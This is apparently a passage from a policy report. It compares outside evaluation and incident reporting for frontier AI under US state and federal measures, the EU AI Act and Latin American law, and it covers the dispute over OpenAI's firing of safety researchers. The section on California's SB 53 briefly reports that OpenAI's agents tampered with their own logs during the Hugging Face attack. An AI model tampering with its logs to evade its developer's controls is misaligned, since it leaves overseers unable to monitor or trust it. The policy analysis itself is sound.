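Any evaluator needs a company's employees to tell it what the company's documents leave out. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerned contact with an evaluator. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the three had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

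ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said it had dismissed the three researchers for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what the researchers had done.

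Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to examine the attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

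These statements do not show who was right. A company has good reasons to control information about its models, because some of that information would help an attacker, and an employee can break a sensible policy while doing useful work. But OpenAI has not said which information the three mishandled, so its remaining staff cannot easily tell what they may say to an evaluator. Cautious employees will probably say less than the rules allow. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA confirmed that manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf could speak to its officials at any time.

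An AI law could include the same protection. Anthropic's framework would forbid retaliation against employees who report problems, but that may not cover employees who only answer an evaluator's questions. California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It protects certain safety staff who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or people with suitable authority inside the company, but it doesn't list outside evaluators.

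OpenAI still works with outside evaluators. On 16 November it signed agreements with four, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI made that promise voluntarily, and no law required the company to keep it.

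### State laws in the United States

In June, Amodei cited three state disclosure laws: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model when they release it. The report must explain how far outside evaluators were involved, but a company can comply by disclosing that none were. The state cannot refuse a release, but it can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

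Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, and the Hugging Face break-in did neither. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, which might have applied because OpenAI's agents had tampered with their own logs. Such a prominent case is hard to classify, which suggests that the definition is too narrow.

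New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A ban of this kind is central to the proposal Amodei made a year later, in June. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban from the act and brought it closer to California's law.

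### The federal order and the White House accord

The federal executive order of 2 June offers developers voluntary security reviews. Amodei welcomed the order as a step towards a greater role for government. The government can also interrupt access to a model by other means, as the Commerce Department did with two Anthropic models that month. But the department did not act under a law that sets out when a model is too dangerous to release.

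On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was nevertheless considering whether to make the accord binding.

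The accord had no deadlines at first. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

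These commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The order of the existing deadlines is also odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to check. Each company will write its own standards and choose and pay its own auditor. This resembles a regulatory market without the licences that Clark and Hadfield proposed as a safeguard against lenient auditors. The administration has not said how it will check that companies keep their promises.

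The accord may still do some good. OpenAI cited it when announcing its agreements with the four assessors, and a company that had hired no auditor by January would have to explain why. But it covers only the companies that signed, which do not include Microsoft or Amazon.

The government is also working on incident reporting. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman as saying that an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications in October. The incident prompted the first action by the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that oversees the accord. Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". One of them, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to report breaches and other problems early.

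*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI, which gives it until 12 February 2027. It has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". These are close to three of the four areas Amodei wants evaluators to test. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

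### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 borrows much of its structure from product-safety law. Makers of lifts, toys and many other goods sold in the EU must show that their products meet basic requirements, usually by following technical standards, before putting the CE mark on them. For some riskier products, the maker must also pay a private body designated by a national government to check its work. This system, which the EU has used for decades, resembles a regulatory market.

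The act applies this system to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, although the developer usually assesses its own product. It largely leaves cars and aircraft to their existing approval laws.

General-purpose models have separate rules, which have applied since August 2025. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in Anthropic's framework. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must reduce any risks found. The developer must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

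In the EU, no authority has to approve a frontier model before release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is closer to American car regulation than to the EU's own type approval for cars, because the company does the checking and the authority can step in afterwards.

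Companies commit to outside evaluation mainly through a voluntary code of practice, which they can use to show that they comply with the act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when no suitable evaluator is available. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems from that August to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The delay did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which are the ones relevant to Amodei's proposal.

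### Latin America

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill (No. 2338 of 2023) in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Like the EU's act, it sorts AI systems by risk. Before releasing a general-purpose model with systemic risk, a developer would have to document its tests for foreseeable dangers. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and the authorities could fine them or suspend a system that broke the rules. The power to suspend systems could matter even though Brazil trains few frontier models, because foreign developers would risk losing Brazilian customers.

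Peru passed a short law promoting AI in 2023 and added detailed regulations in 2025. The regulations ban some uses of AI and set conditions for others, such as in hiring and education, but they do not require anyone to test a frontier model before its release. They are closer to the rules on use that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend than to the aviation-style rules Amodei calls for.

Amodei's June proposal goes further than any of the measures compared here, especially in requiring an outside tester:

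| | Testing before release | Outside tester | Power to block | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei's June proposal** | Compulsory | Government agency or licensed private evaluator | Yes | Prompt |
| **California, SB 53** | Company follows its own published plan | Optional; company must disclose any role | No | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| **New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027)** | Company follows its own published plan | Not required | No; removed before the act took effect | 72 hours |
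| **US federal order and accord** | Voluntary government review | Signatories have agreed to hire an auditor | No licensing power | Task force demands prompt notice; system not yet built |
| **EU AI Act** | Company must evaluate the model | Under the voluntary code, with exceptions | No prior approval; Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Without undue delay |
| **Brazil, Senate bill** | Company must document its tests | Not required for release | No prior approval; authorities could suspend a system | Serious incidents |
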